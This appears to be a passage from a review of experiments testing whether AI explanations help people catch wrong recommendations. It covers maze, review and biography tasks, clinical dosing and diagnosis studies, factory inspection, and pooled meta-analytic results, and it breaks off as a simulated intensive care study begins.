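Someone can understand an explanation and still accept a wrong recommendation, so researchers also test decisions directly. In a typical laboratory experiment, online workers classify reviews or solve puzzles with advice from a program that is sometimes wrong. Each task is a single prediction, so unlike in a control problem, accepting an error doesn't change the next case. But every case has a known answer, so researchers can calculate a catch rate, and they can test hundreds of people.

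### The standard design

The experimenters pick cases in which they know the program's errors, or plant errors themselves. They then assign each participant at random to one of three conditions:

- no AI, where people decide on their own;
- AI alone, where they see a recommendation, sometimes with the program's confidence in it;
- AI with explanation, where they also see reasons for the recommendation.

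The effect of an explanation is the difference in results between AI advice with an explanation and the same advice without one. A study that only compares explained advice with no advice cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice.

The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of conditions. In a hypothetical example, a program gives 50 yes-or-no recommendations, 8 of them wrong.

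| | AI alone | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Sound recommendations stopped | 2 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Agreement with the program | 88% | 96% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 88% | 88% |

Accuracy is the same in both conditions, but people who see the explanation catch half as many errors. If a missed error could kill a patient and a needless stop causes a one-minute delay, the explanation has made things worse. Readers can't detect this harm from the rise in agreement either, because people could be accepting more correct recommendations, more wrong ones, or both.

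Accuracy can also rise for reasons largely unrelated to catching errors. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), participants read descriptions of how an AI behaved on certain kinds of cases, including where it tended to fail. Their accuracy improved, but often not mainly because they corrected those failures. More consistently, they relied on the AI more in cases the descriptions didn't cover.

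### Experiments that found no gain

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) used the standard design with 300 online workers. Half predicted whether defendants in the COMPAS data would reoffend, and the other half predicted whether people in census data had a high income. The explanations came from Anchor LIME, a method that identifies which features were enough to determine the program's prediction. Each participant made 50 decisions after 10 practice ones and learned after each whether it was correct.

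On the income task, people with AI advice were more accurate than people without it, whether or not they saw explanations. The explanations made no significant difference. On the COMPAS task, accuracy did not differ significantly among the three conditions. People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to detect its errors, but explanations did not significantly improve that ability. Only 14 of the 200 people with AI advice were more accurate than the AI itself, and 10 of them were in the COMPAS group that saw no explanations.

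With 50 people per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about five percentage points on the COMPAS task, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used more participants and a stricter test. They noticed that earlier studies reporting a benefit had used an AI much more accurate than people. In a nutrition study, for example, people alone were right 46% of the time, the AI 75%, and the two together 74%. On such a task, even a worthless explanation raises people's accuracy if it persuades them to accept more of the AI's recommendations.

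Their own experiments, with 1,626 users, therefore used an AI about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). On the review tasks, a bonus for high scores made it unprofitable to accept every recommendation. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other participants also saw explanations, in the form of highlighted words or, for the LSAT questions, short written arguments.

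On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. People who also saw highlighted words reached 88%. Given the spread of the scores, the true gain from highlighting could be about one percentage point at most. Explanations produced no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

The average combines two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer generally made people more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, explanations made people less accurate on beer reviews and LSAT questions but improved their performance on book reviews by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found the AI's errors on book reviews obvious and learned to rely on it less.

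They also tried an adaptive version that added an argument for the second-best answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less in those cases, as intended, but their final accuracy, which also depends on finding the right answer, did not improve significantly.

On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw adaptive explanations written by a human expert found the AI helpful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The accuracy results don't show that the explanations helped. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) reports a similar mismatch between how useful people found explanations and how well they performed. Its participants saw one explanation based on a claim's content and another based on social information. Together, the explanations significantly improved misinformation detection only when they agreed.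 When they conflicted, participants still rated the pair more useful than a single explanation.

Explanations can also affect which recommendations people override without making them better at spotting errors. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had people check an AI's predictions of someone's occupation from a short biography. Explanations that highlighted words in the biography did not help them tell right predictions from wrong ones. People overrode more of the predictions that fitted gender stereotypes when the highlighted words were about gender, and tended to leave stereotyped errors in place when the words seemed relevant to the job.

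### Wrong reasons for right answers

A bad explanation can do harm even when the recommendation is correct. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people to identify the architectural styles of buildings. Participants had no AI support, AI advice alone, advice with correct explanations, or advice with incorrect explanations. Afterwards they did the task without the AI.

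People who had received incorrect explanations for correct advice performed worse once they worked without the AI, and they gave flawed accounts of how to tell the styles apart. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect. These participants also did worse while still working with the AI.

The experiment's explanations were wrong about buildings, which is different from misdescribing the model. Even an accurate description of a model may reveal that a dosing policy relies on a medically irrelevant detail. A trainee who mistakes that detail for medical knowledge could become worse at catching errors later. A study that measures only the share of errors caught while the explanations are in use would miss this effect. Experienced doctors may be less vulnerable, since the task required no previous knowledge of architecture.

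### The maze experiments

The best evidence that explanations can help people catch errors comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). In five studies, 731 online participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was connected to the start, and the AI named the correct exit about 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the AI's chosen exit, and this path went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

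The researchers varied the difficulty by using mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in hard ones. Overall accuracy in the hard mazes also rose, so people did not catch more errors simply by rejecting more advice.

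Another group received the path as a list of words, such as "left, up, right", and had to trace each step on the maze to check it. Overreliance was higher than with the highlighted path, even though both explanations contained the same information. It was no different from overreliance with no explanation.

A smaller exploratory study made the errors easier to see. In one version, the path stopped where it met a wall. In another, it turned blue after crossing the wall, and nobody who saw that version accepted a wrong answer. But only 15 people saw it, and each encountered three errors. Even if all 45 decisions were independent, the result would be compatible with a true overreliance rate of up to about 8%.

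The blue path is also an odd explanation. To colour it, the software has to detect that the path crosses a wall, so it could reject the answer without human help. The ordinary highlighted path is a fairer test of human oversight, because people have to notice the crossing themselves.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off between effort and benefit. A person can accept the AI's recommendation, which takes almost no effort, or engage with the task by solving it alone or checking the AI's answer. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier than solving the task alone. An easy maze is already quick to solve, so the path saves little effort. In a hard maze, the path saves a lot of searching, unless it is written in a form that is laborious to check.

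A simplified formula makes the trade-off clearer. Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of errors that a careful check would correct, B the value of a correct answer, and k the cost of checking in time and effort. If checking never leads people to reject sound advice, it is worthwhile when:

p × c × B > k

One of the maze studies tested the effect of B by paying participants either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. The AI was wrong in 4 of the 16 mazes, so correcting every error would earn participants an average of 0.25 cents more per maze at the low rate and 12.5 cents more at the high rate. Participants overrelied less when the bonus was higher, which is hard to explain if overreliance is only an unavoidable bias.

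In the last study, participants chose between earning 100 credits with only the AI's answer and earning fewer credits with an explanation as well. They were willing to give up about 17 more credits for the explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written explanation. The stakes were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents, but the choices fit the account.

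By this formula, if the AI were wrong in 2% of mazes instead of 25%, checking would earn only 1 cent per maze even at the high bonus. People would therefore be expected to check less as a policy improves, so a catch rate measured with frequent errors may be too optimistic for a product that seldom fails. A doctor has far more at stake than 50 cents, which is a reason to check more, but on a busy ward each minute of checking also takes time from other work.

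The account could explain why Bansal's participants gained nothing from the explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that judging a review was too easy for an explanation to save effort, while the arguments for the LSAT questions were too complicated to check. This is plausible, but they proposed it after the results were known.

A maze path is an unusually good explanation because it contains everything a person needs to check the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that methods such as SHAP do not necessarily show people whether a prediction is right. An air traffic tool could give an explanation more like the maze path by drawing the aircraft's projected tracks, so that a controller could see whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other.

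### Tasks that are hard to decide

Harder mazes took more effort to solve, but anyone with enough patience could find the one correct exit. In many real decisions, several answers remain plausible however much effort people make. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied this second kind of difficulty in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*.

Two hundred people read short biographies and chose among five professions, such as surgeon and physician. All of them saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw which words had counted for or against it. The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty is:

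d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

The value is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. For the 14 biographies that the AI got wrong, the value ranged from 0.1, where 92% of people agreed, to 0.66, where 47% did.

Explanations reduced overreliance when the biographies were easy, but the benefit shrank as difficulty rose. For the hardest ones, explanations may even have increased overreliance, though this result is tentative because it depends on only a few biographies.

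This seems to contradict the maze studies, in which explanations helped only with hard tasks. Much of the conflict disappears because the tasks were hard in different ways. A path through a hard maze lets people check an answer that they couldn't easily find themselves, whereas highlighted words in an ambiguous biography don't show which profession is correct. The cost-benefit account still doesn't predict the gain on easy biographies, where an explanation should save little effort, and Zhang and colleagues hadn't expected it either. The gain may occur because people who already know the answer can see from the highlighted words that the AI relied on something irrelevant.

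An earlier study by Wang and Yin, which Zhang and colleagues discuss, is consistent with this. Explanations that showed each feature's contribution made participants' reliance more appropriate in a task they knew more about, but not in one they knew less about.

Choosing a sepsis dose within the disputed range is more like judging an ambiguous biography than solving a large maze. A doctor can recognise a grossly excessive dose without help, and a feature ranking might reveal the faulty reading behind it. But these results give little reason to expect the same ranking to help a doctor choose between two defensible doses.

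### Do long experiments cause overreliance?

Zhang and colleagues kept their experiment short because overly long studies may contribute to overreliance. A tired or bored participant accepts more recommendations, so an experimenter might blame the explanation for overreliance that the study's length caused. Alufaisan's participants made 60 decisions in about 18 minutes, including practice, and Bansal's judged 50 reviews. Zhang's made 30 decisions, 20 of them with the AI.

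In the main phase of the maze experiment, participants solved 30 easy and medium mazes but only 15 hard ones, because the hard ones took longer. The benefit of explanations appeared only in this shorter series. The series length could have contributed to the difference in results between hard and medium mazes, but it can't explain why people with a highlighted path did better than others who solved the same number of hard mazes without one.

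Fatigue is unlikely to explain all the disappointing results. Bansal's LSAT participants answered only 20 questions and still gained nothing from explanations. Researchers could test for fatigue more directly by randomising the order of the errors and comparing how often people catch early and late ones. If catch rates fall over a long session, the finding would be relevant to operators, whose shifts last much longer than 18 minutes.

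### Making people decide first or slow down

If people accept advice because that takes the least effort, designers can make accepting it take more effort. Some interfaces require users to record their own answer before they see the recommendation, and others make them wait to see it. Psychologists call these measures cognitive forcing functions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which forcing functions reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations, but also made people accept fewer correct predictions. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that chose software by user satisfaction might reject the more effective design.

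Whether the extra catches justify the extra needless stops depends on how often the policy is wrong. Suppose a waiting period raises the catch rate from 40% to 60% and the false-stop rate from 5% to 8%. For 10,000 recommendations, the effects would be:

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Extra errors caught | Extra needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in most of the maze studies | 400 | 240 |
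| 2% | 40 | 294 |

In the laboratory, the same intervention produces more caught errors than needless stops, but when errors are rare it produces about seven needless stops for each error caught. The time spent waiting is another drawback, and it matters more to an air traffic controller with two converging aircraft than to a doctor reviewing an hourly dose.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) proposes a more selective approach, which allocates decision time according to the AI's confidence to counter anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In Bansal's review tasks, 7 of the AI's 8 errors were in the half of cases with the lowest confidence, so extra time on those cases would have covered all but one error. But a control policy's action values might be a poor guide to its errors, because they can be badly wrong for rarely used doses.

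Prompts that encourage people to think don't always improve their performance. In one comparison in *Engaging with AI* (2025), neither questions from the AI nor a feedback mechanism that encouraged self-assessment significantly improved performance, and neither did visual explanations.

### Pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses its 370 results as Hedges' g, the difference in performance divided by the standard deviation, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

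| People with AI, compared with | All results | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better of people alone or AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |
| People alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations made no significant difference to either result.

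The pooled comparison of explanations is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment because it compares results from different studies, and those with explanations may have used different tasks, participants or programs. The results also vary widely, so the average could be near zero because some explanations help, like the highlighted maze paths, while others do harm. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on other factors, such as the type of AI, but had too few studies to test this.

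Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered much more. The combination beat both when people were better, with an effect size of 0.46, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. The study of behaviour descriptions mentioned earlier shows the same pattern, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both of its tasks. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

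If that is right, human oversight works least well where companies have the strongest case for using an opaque policy, which is where the policy outperforms its supervisors. But 315 of the 370 results come from decision tasks scored by accuracy, which counts every error equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that keeping a person in the process can still make sense if that person prevents rare but very serious errors, even when this lowers average accuracy somewhat.

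## Experiments with professionals on recorded cases

Professionals might benefit more from an explanation than online workers do, because they can recognize a sensible reason for a decision. To test this, researchers show doctors or factory inspectors recorded or invented cases on a screen, along with advice from an AI. Wrong advice harms nobody, and many participants can judge the same case. But as in the laboratory experiments, each case ends when the participant makes a decision.

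### Advice that shifts a dose

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports the experiment closest to the sepsis example. In it, 86 intensive care doctors with a median of 11 years' experience each prescribed fluids and a vasopressor for 16 patients. They had no advice for some patients, and for others they saw the doses that other doctors had prescribed, the suggestion of the AI Clinician (the sepsis policy trained on hospital records), or that suggestion with a simple feature ranking.

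Doctors who saw the AI's suggestion prescribed fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those of doctors who saw the same patients without advice. When the suggestion came with the feature ranking, the difference was 85 ml. The vasopressor dose shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the ranking. Seeing other doctors' prescriptions shifted the fluid dose by 70 ml an hour, which was not statistically significant. Doctors took about 83 seconds per patient with the ranking and 79 with only the AI's dose, so most of them can't have studied the ranking for long.

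These figures are not catch rates, because calculating a catch rate requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and nobody knows that for most sepsis doses. Suppose doctors would normally give 100 ml of fluid an hour, the policy recommends 300, and doctors who see this recommendation give 190. The extra 90 ml helps a patient who needs 300 but harms one who has a weak heart and needs 50.

Nearly equal averages can also hide a large difference in how doctors respond to sound and wrong advice. Suppose half of the recommendations are wrong, and doctors without explanations shift their doses by 90 ml whether the advice is sound or wrong. With explanations, they might shift by 130 ml when the advice is sound and 40 ml when it is wrong. The average would be 85 ml, as in the experiment, and the explanations would be very good at helping doctors tell sound advice from wrong advice. But the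 average would be the same if the two shifts were swapped. The measure also counts changes in either direction, so part of the shift may be ordinary variation among doctors.

The doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their ratings were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice. Several said that the listed variables made little physiological sense. That could be a reason to distrust a recommendation, but the experiment can't show whether the doctors who noticed it made better decisions.

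It is easier to measure how often doctors catch errors in diagnosis than in dosing. The same paper cites a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice on a skin problem. For dosing, researchers could insert doses that experts agree are dangerous into recorded cases or a bedside simulation and count how many doctors refuse them.

### Insulin doses with a reference answer

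In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a neural network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Three specialists agreed on a reference dose for each of 40 cases. Eight other clinicians then judged the cases three times: on their own, with the AI's dose, and with the AI's dose plus an explanation.

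| | Unaided | With AI dose | With AI dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The mean absolute error is the average distance from the specialists' dose. The plain recommendation reduced it by 0.13 units and the explanation by a further 0.12. The total reduction of 0.25 units was statistically significant, but neither step was significant by itself. He and colleagues write that the plain recommendation contributed little and that explanations may sometimes be indispensable, but their averages don't support such a sharp contrast, since the two reductions were nearly equal.

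Even the 0.12 may not be due to the explanation. All eight clinicians judged the same 40 patients in every condition and went through the conditions in the same order, at least a week apart. The researchers didn't tell them the cases were repeats, but people may still improve when they consider a case for the third time. He and colleagues acknowledge that the order may have had a minor effect. A second group that judged the cases three times without any AI would have shown how large that effect was.

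Less experienced clinicians appeared to benefit more than senior ones, but each group had only four people, so one unusually careful junior clinician could noticeably change the result.

Mean error is also a poor measure of dangerous doses. In a set of 40 doses, a single error of 10 units adds 0.25 units to the mean, as much as the entire improvement in the experiment. A tool could therefore lower the mean error by correcting many harmless errors even if a dangerous dose got through. To measure a catch rate, the researchers would have had to count how often clinicians rejected the AI's dose when it was badly wrong.

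Among the senior clinicians, the explanation raised confidence significantly but improved accuracy only modestly. This is also a concern, because a doctor who feels surer without being much more accurate has less reason to double-check a dose or ask a colleague.

### Editing the explanation but not the policy

The insulin explanations came from a method related to SHAP, which estimates the contributions of pairs of inputs as well as single ones. This makes sense for insulin, because a rise in glucose means something different after a reduced dose than after an increased one. The first version sometimes gave reasons that the doctors considered medically wrong, so He and colleagues added medical rules to the calculation. In simplified form, the method looks for the explanation with the lowest value of:

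mismatch with the network's outputs + λ × conflict with the medical rules

The mismatch term measures fidelity. A larger weight λ trades more fidelity for agreement with the doctors.

In one case, the hospital had reduced a patient's lunchtime insulin from 6 units to 3, and the glucose reading after lunch had then risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. This combination is a reason to give more insulin, but in the original explanation it counted as a reason to give less. After the researchers added a rule, it counted as a reason to give more, although the network and its recommended dose had not changed.

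The original mistake may have come from the explanation method misreading the network, in which case the rule made the explanation more accurate. Or the network may really have treated the rise in glucose as a reason for less insulin, in which case the rule hid a fault that a doctor ought to know about. Specialists rated 74.3% of the items in the final explanations as fully correct, compared with 52.5% in the original version, but they were judging whether the reasons made medical sense, so their ratings can't show which of these happened. Another rule stopped the explanations from overemphasizing missing records, although a doctor may want to know when a dose depends heavily on a value that nobody measured.

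The researchers also tested nonsense explanations, which they made by randomly shuffling the features and their contributions in ten cases. Experts checked that none of the results described a rare but plausible situation. The clinicians still saw the AI's usual doses and didn't know that the explanations were faulty. The benefit of the explanations weakened and sometimes reversed, and junior clinicians were the most vulnerable.

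So the clinicians reacted to what the explanations contained. The sepsis dosing paper describes an earlier non-medical experiment in which people followed advice more when it came with an explanation, whether good or poor. The insulin result is harder to interpret than it looks, because the benefit score combines accuracy with confidence. A doctor who keeps the right dose but becomes less sure of it after reading a nonsensical explanation may lose points for a reasonable reaction. The test also changed only the explanations, so it doesn't show whether clinicians can use a good explanation to reject a bad dose.

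### Choosing an antidepressant

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as 1 (best), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst). Each clinician made 5 choices alone and 12 with simulated AI advice, which was deliberately wrong in 4 cases. For a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for example, the wrong advice was venlafaxine, which is less suitable for such patients according to guidelines.

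Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice and 0.356 with it, although the simulated AI alone would have scored 0.667. Correct advice raised the score only to 0.384, not a significant gain, so clinicians must have rejected much of it. Wrong advice significantly reduced the score, to 0.299.

The researchers also varied the explanations from case to case, so every clinician saw each type. A placebo explanation stated only that the advice depended on the patient's diagnosis codes. A feature-based explanation listed four aspects of the patient's history that contributed to the recommendation. A third type gave specialists' rules of thumb, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

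| Wrong advice with | Average score |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.298 |
| Placebo explanation | 0.311 |
| Feature-based explanation | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.327 |

Clinicians given wrong advice with a feature-based explanation scored 0.262, significantly below the unaided score of 0.357 but not significantly below the 0.298 for wrong advice without an explanation. The explanations therefore did not protect clinicians from wrong advice. The average score was lower with them than without, but the experiment doesn't establish that they made the harm worse.

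The reference answers are open to dispute. A score of 0.357 means that the clinicians' usual choices fell below what the specialists called fair. This may be because ordinary practice is poor or because psychiatrists legitimately disagree about these patients. Sepsis researchers would face the same problem if they used a panel to decide which doses were errors.

Clinicians who rated themselves more familiar with machine learning were more confident but slightly less accurate. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. These self-ratings are weak evidence about the effect of formal training, but a hospital shouldn't assume that staff who know more about AI will be better at judging its advice.

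### Good reasons for a wrong diagnosis

An explanation can describe the patient correctly even when the recommendation is wrong. For example, it might correctly locate a real shadow on an X-ray but attribute it to the wrong disease. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, studied such cases with 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists.

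Each participant judged 80 images, and for each one the AI suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia. It was right 70% of the time. Participants saw the suggestion alone, with a saliency map, with a written explanation, or with both. Three radiologists had rated how correct each explanation was about the image, and the researchers divided the explanations at the midpoint of these ratings, which gives four combinations:

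| | AI's finding is wrong | AI's finding is right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation with a low rating | Revealing | Confusing |
| Explanation with a high rating | Misleading | Convincing |

Averaged over all the images, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four displays. When the AI was wrong, however, participants who saw only a written explanation were right less often than those who saw a saliency map (by 6.2 percentage points) or both (by 7.3 points). They were about 10 points more likely to accept a wrong finding if its written explanation had a high rating than if they had seen no explanation.

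Written explanations made people agree with the AI more in general. This helped when the finding was right but the explanation was poor, because people still accepted the finding. People rejected fewer correct findings but also caught fewer errors, as in several of the laboratory experiments.

Showing the text and the saliency map together gave the best results, but only when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice. In these cases, labelled "revealing" and "convincing", participants who saw both were right 6.3 points more often than those who saw no explanation. When the quality did not match, in the "confusing" and "misleading" cases, saliency maps reduced accuracy by 4.9 points.

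This makes the changes to the insulin explanations look riskier. A doctor has a chance to notice a wrong dose if its explanation is visibly odd. Medical rules that make every explanation sound sensible could turn some of these revealing cases into misleading ones. Kayser and colleagues rated explanations by whether they were true of the image, not whether they were faithful to the model, so their results don't show that faithful explanations would always reveal errors, and a policy can choose a wrong dose for reasons that look sound.

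The participants preferred the written explanations and liked the saliency maps least. They believed the AI with saliency maps was about 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier produced the findings in both cases. If a manufacturer let doctors choose the display, they would probably choose text alone, which was the worst option when the AI was wrong.

### Flaws that should have been obvious

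Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, made the warning signs much stronger. They randomly assigned 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to see AI predictions with or without heatmaps. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. Each saw some predictions from a reasonably accurate model and others from deliberately biased models.

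One of these models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The model's heatmap highlighted features related to age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had intended the flaws to be obvious and expected participants to stop relying on the predictions.

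Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 points with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heatmaps. This difference between biased models with and without heatmaps, 2.3 points after rounding, was not statistically significant.

The confidence interval for that difference runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heatmaps could have removed more than half of the harm or none of it. The University of Michigan's announcement that clinicians can't catch bad advice even with an explanation therefore overstates the result. But if doctors don't reliably catch a wrong pneumonia prediction when the heatmap highlights the patient's bones, they probably won't catch one from a subtler sign either.

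To benefit from such a heatmap, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is outside the lungs, conclude that the model is using something irrelevant, and then make the diagnosis without the model's help. Someone who takes the first two steps can still fail at the third. Clinicians may also have assumed that the AI could see something in the bones that they couldn't, though the experiment didn't test this.

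### Heatmaps on the factory floor

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the best result with professionals. In a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing or wrong component. All the workers saw a score from 0 to 100 for each image, and a score below 90 suggested a defect. About half, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

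A separate experiment gave 113 American radiologists 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed lung lesions, again with or without a heatmap.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI assessments overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Correct AI assessments overruled | 6.5% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
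| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items people found and the share of sound items they passed. It rose significantly in both experiments.

In the factory, the heatmap raised the catch rate and lowered the false-stop rate. Workers with heatmaps were no slower, at about five seconds per image, and most of them outperformed the AI, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

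The AI also made few errors, as a good product would. Its accuracy figures imply five wrong assessments in 200, or 2.5%. This partly answers the worry that people only catch errors when errors are frequent, but it also means the catch rates depend on few cases. Participants missed 15 of 110 errors without heatmaps and 4 of 130 with them, all on the same five boards. Senoner and colleagues also point out that 14% of the images in both experiments showed a defect or lesion. This is more than participants would normally see at work, so the participants may have looked more carefully than usual.

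The radiologists improved because heatmaps made them less likely to overrule the AI when it was right. Their catch rate fell by about seven points. The article reports no significance test for that fall, which could be due to chance, since the AI made only about five errors in the 50 images. The averages work out to 4.4 fewer needless stops and 0.3 more missed errors per radiologist. Both groups found the same share of lesions, and the change is worthwhile if a needless stop leads to a scan the patient doesn't need. But it is not evidence that heatmaps help radiologists catch an AI's mistakes.

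### Reviews of the medical evidence

Two 2026 reviews suggest that results are mixed in other experiments too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight (15.7%) of the studies it examined as having a low risk of bias. In one of these eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a saliency map, but the gain from adding the map was not significant. As in the insulin study, participants received the explanation last, so any benefit from practice would have made the explanation seem more helpful.

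*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews a wider range of medical work. Of 87 studies that compared people alone with people assisted by AI, 76 reported positive outcomes, but these comparisons don't isolate the effect of explanations. The review finds both positive and negative effects when it looks at explainability and the communication of uncertainty as design features.

### Is a visible defect easier to check than a dose?

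The factory workers saw a picture of a faultless circuit board next to each board they inspected, as they do in their normal work. Few doctors have such a reference. When the heatmap marked a spot, the workers could compare the two pictures there and see whether a component was missing. This fits the effort-of-checking account from the maze experiments, since checking one spot takes much less effort than searching the whole board. People recruited online, with no experience of the factory, gained almost as much from the heatmaps as the workers did (6.3 points of balanced accuracy compared with 7.7), so using the heatmaps apparently took little expertise.

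A heatmap can also show where a lung lesion is, but a faint shadow can be hard to judge even when it is marked. If the AI misses a lesion, its heatmap may not mark it either. The circuit board heatmaps showed deviations from a faultless product, so they might reveal a defect even when the overall score was too high. This could explain part of the difference between the two experiments, although Senoner and colleagues didn't test it.

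A dose has no location that a doctor can check. If a feature ranking attributes a vasopressor dose of 0.20 to low blood pressure, the doctor can confirm that the pressure is low but has nothing on the screen to compare with 0.20. The doctor still has to work out the right dose, so the explanation saves almost no effort. On this account, the intensive care doctors had little reason to use the ranking, however faithful it was to the policy.

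Some dosing errors are easier to check because the fault lies in an input. If an insulin explanation lists body weight as the main reason for a high dose, and the record gives 96 kg for a patient who weighs 69 kg, a nurse can see the mistake. A ranking could also expose an old laboratory result or a reading from a loose sensor. By directing attention to the faulty input, the explanation does roughly what the factory heatmap does.

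Rankings are less useful when the policy has overlooked something, because they list only the factors that contributed to a recommendation, not those that should have. A psychiatrist checking the venlafaxine recommendation, for example, needed a reminder of the patient's heart disease. The rules of thumb that Jacobs and colleagues showed clinicians included reasons for and against a drug. Clinicians who received wrong advice scored highest with these rules, though the differences between explanations could be due to chance. An experiment on dosing could test the idea directly by planting some errors in the inputs and others in the policy's judgement, then counting how many of each kind doctors caught.

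## Simulator studies with physicians and air traffic controllers

A recorded case on a screen leaves out much of what an operator works with, such as a patient to examine or a colleague waiting for an answer. A simulator restores some of this and still lets researchers insert dangerous recommendations. Two European teams have used simulators to study sepsis dosing with practicing physicians and conflicts between aircraft with professional air traffic controllers. Psychologists have run similar experiments on unmanned vehicles and ships, though mostly with students.

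### A simulated intensive care ward

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, measured how often doctors stop a dangerous dose, which the earlier experiment with the AI Clinician's advice could not do. The 38 participants were intensive care physicians, about half of them with at least five years' experience. Each visited a simulation suite in London that had a mannequin to examine, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart, and a researcher playing the bedside nurse. They reviewed six patients with sepsis, following the same steps each time:

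1. The physician assessed the patient and chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour.
2. A large screen showed the AI's recommended doses and four explanations.
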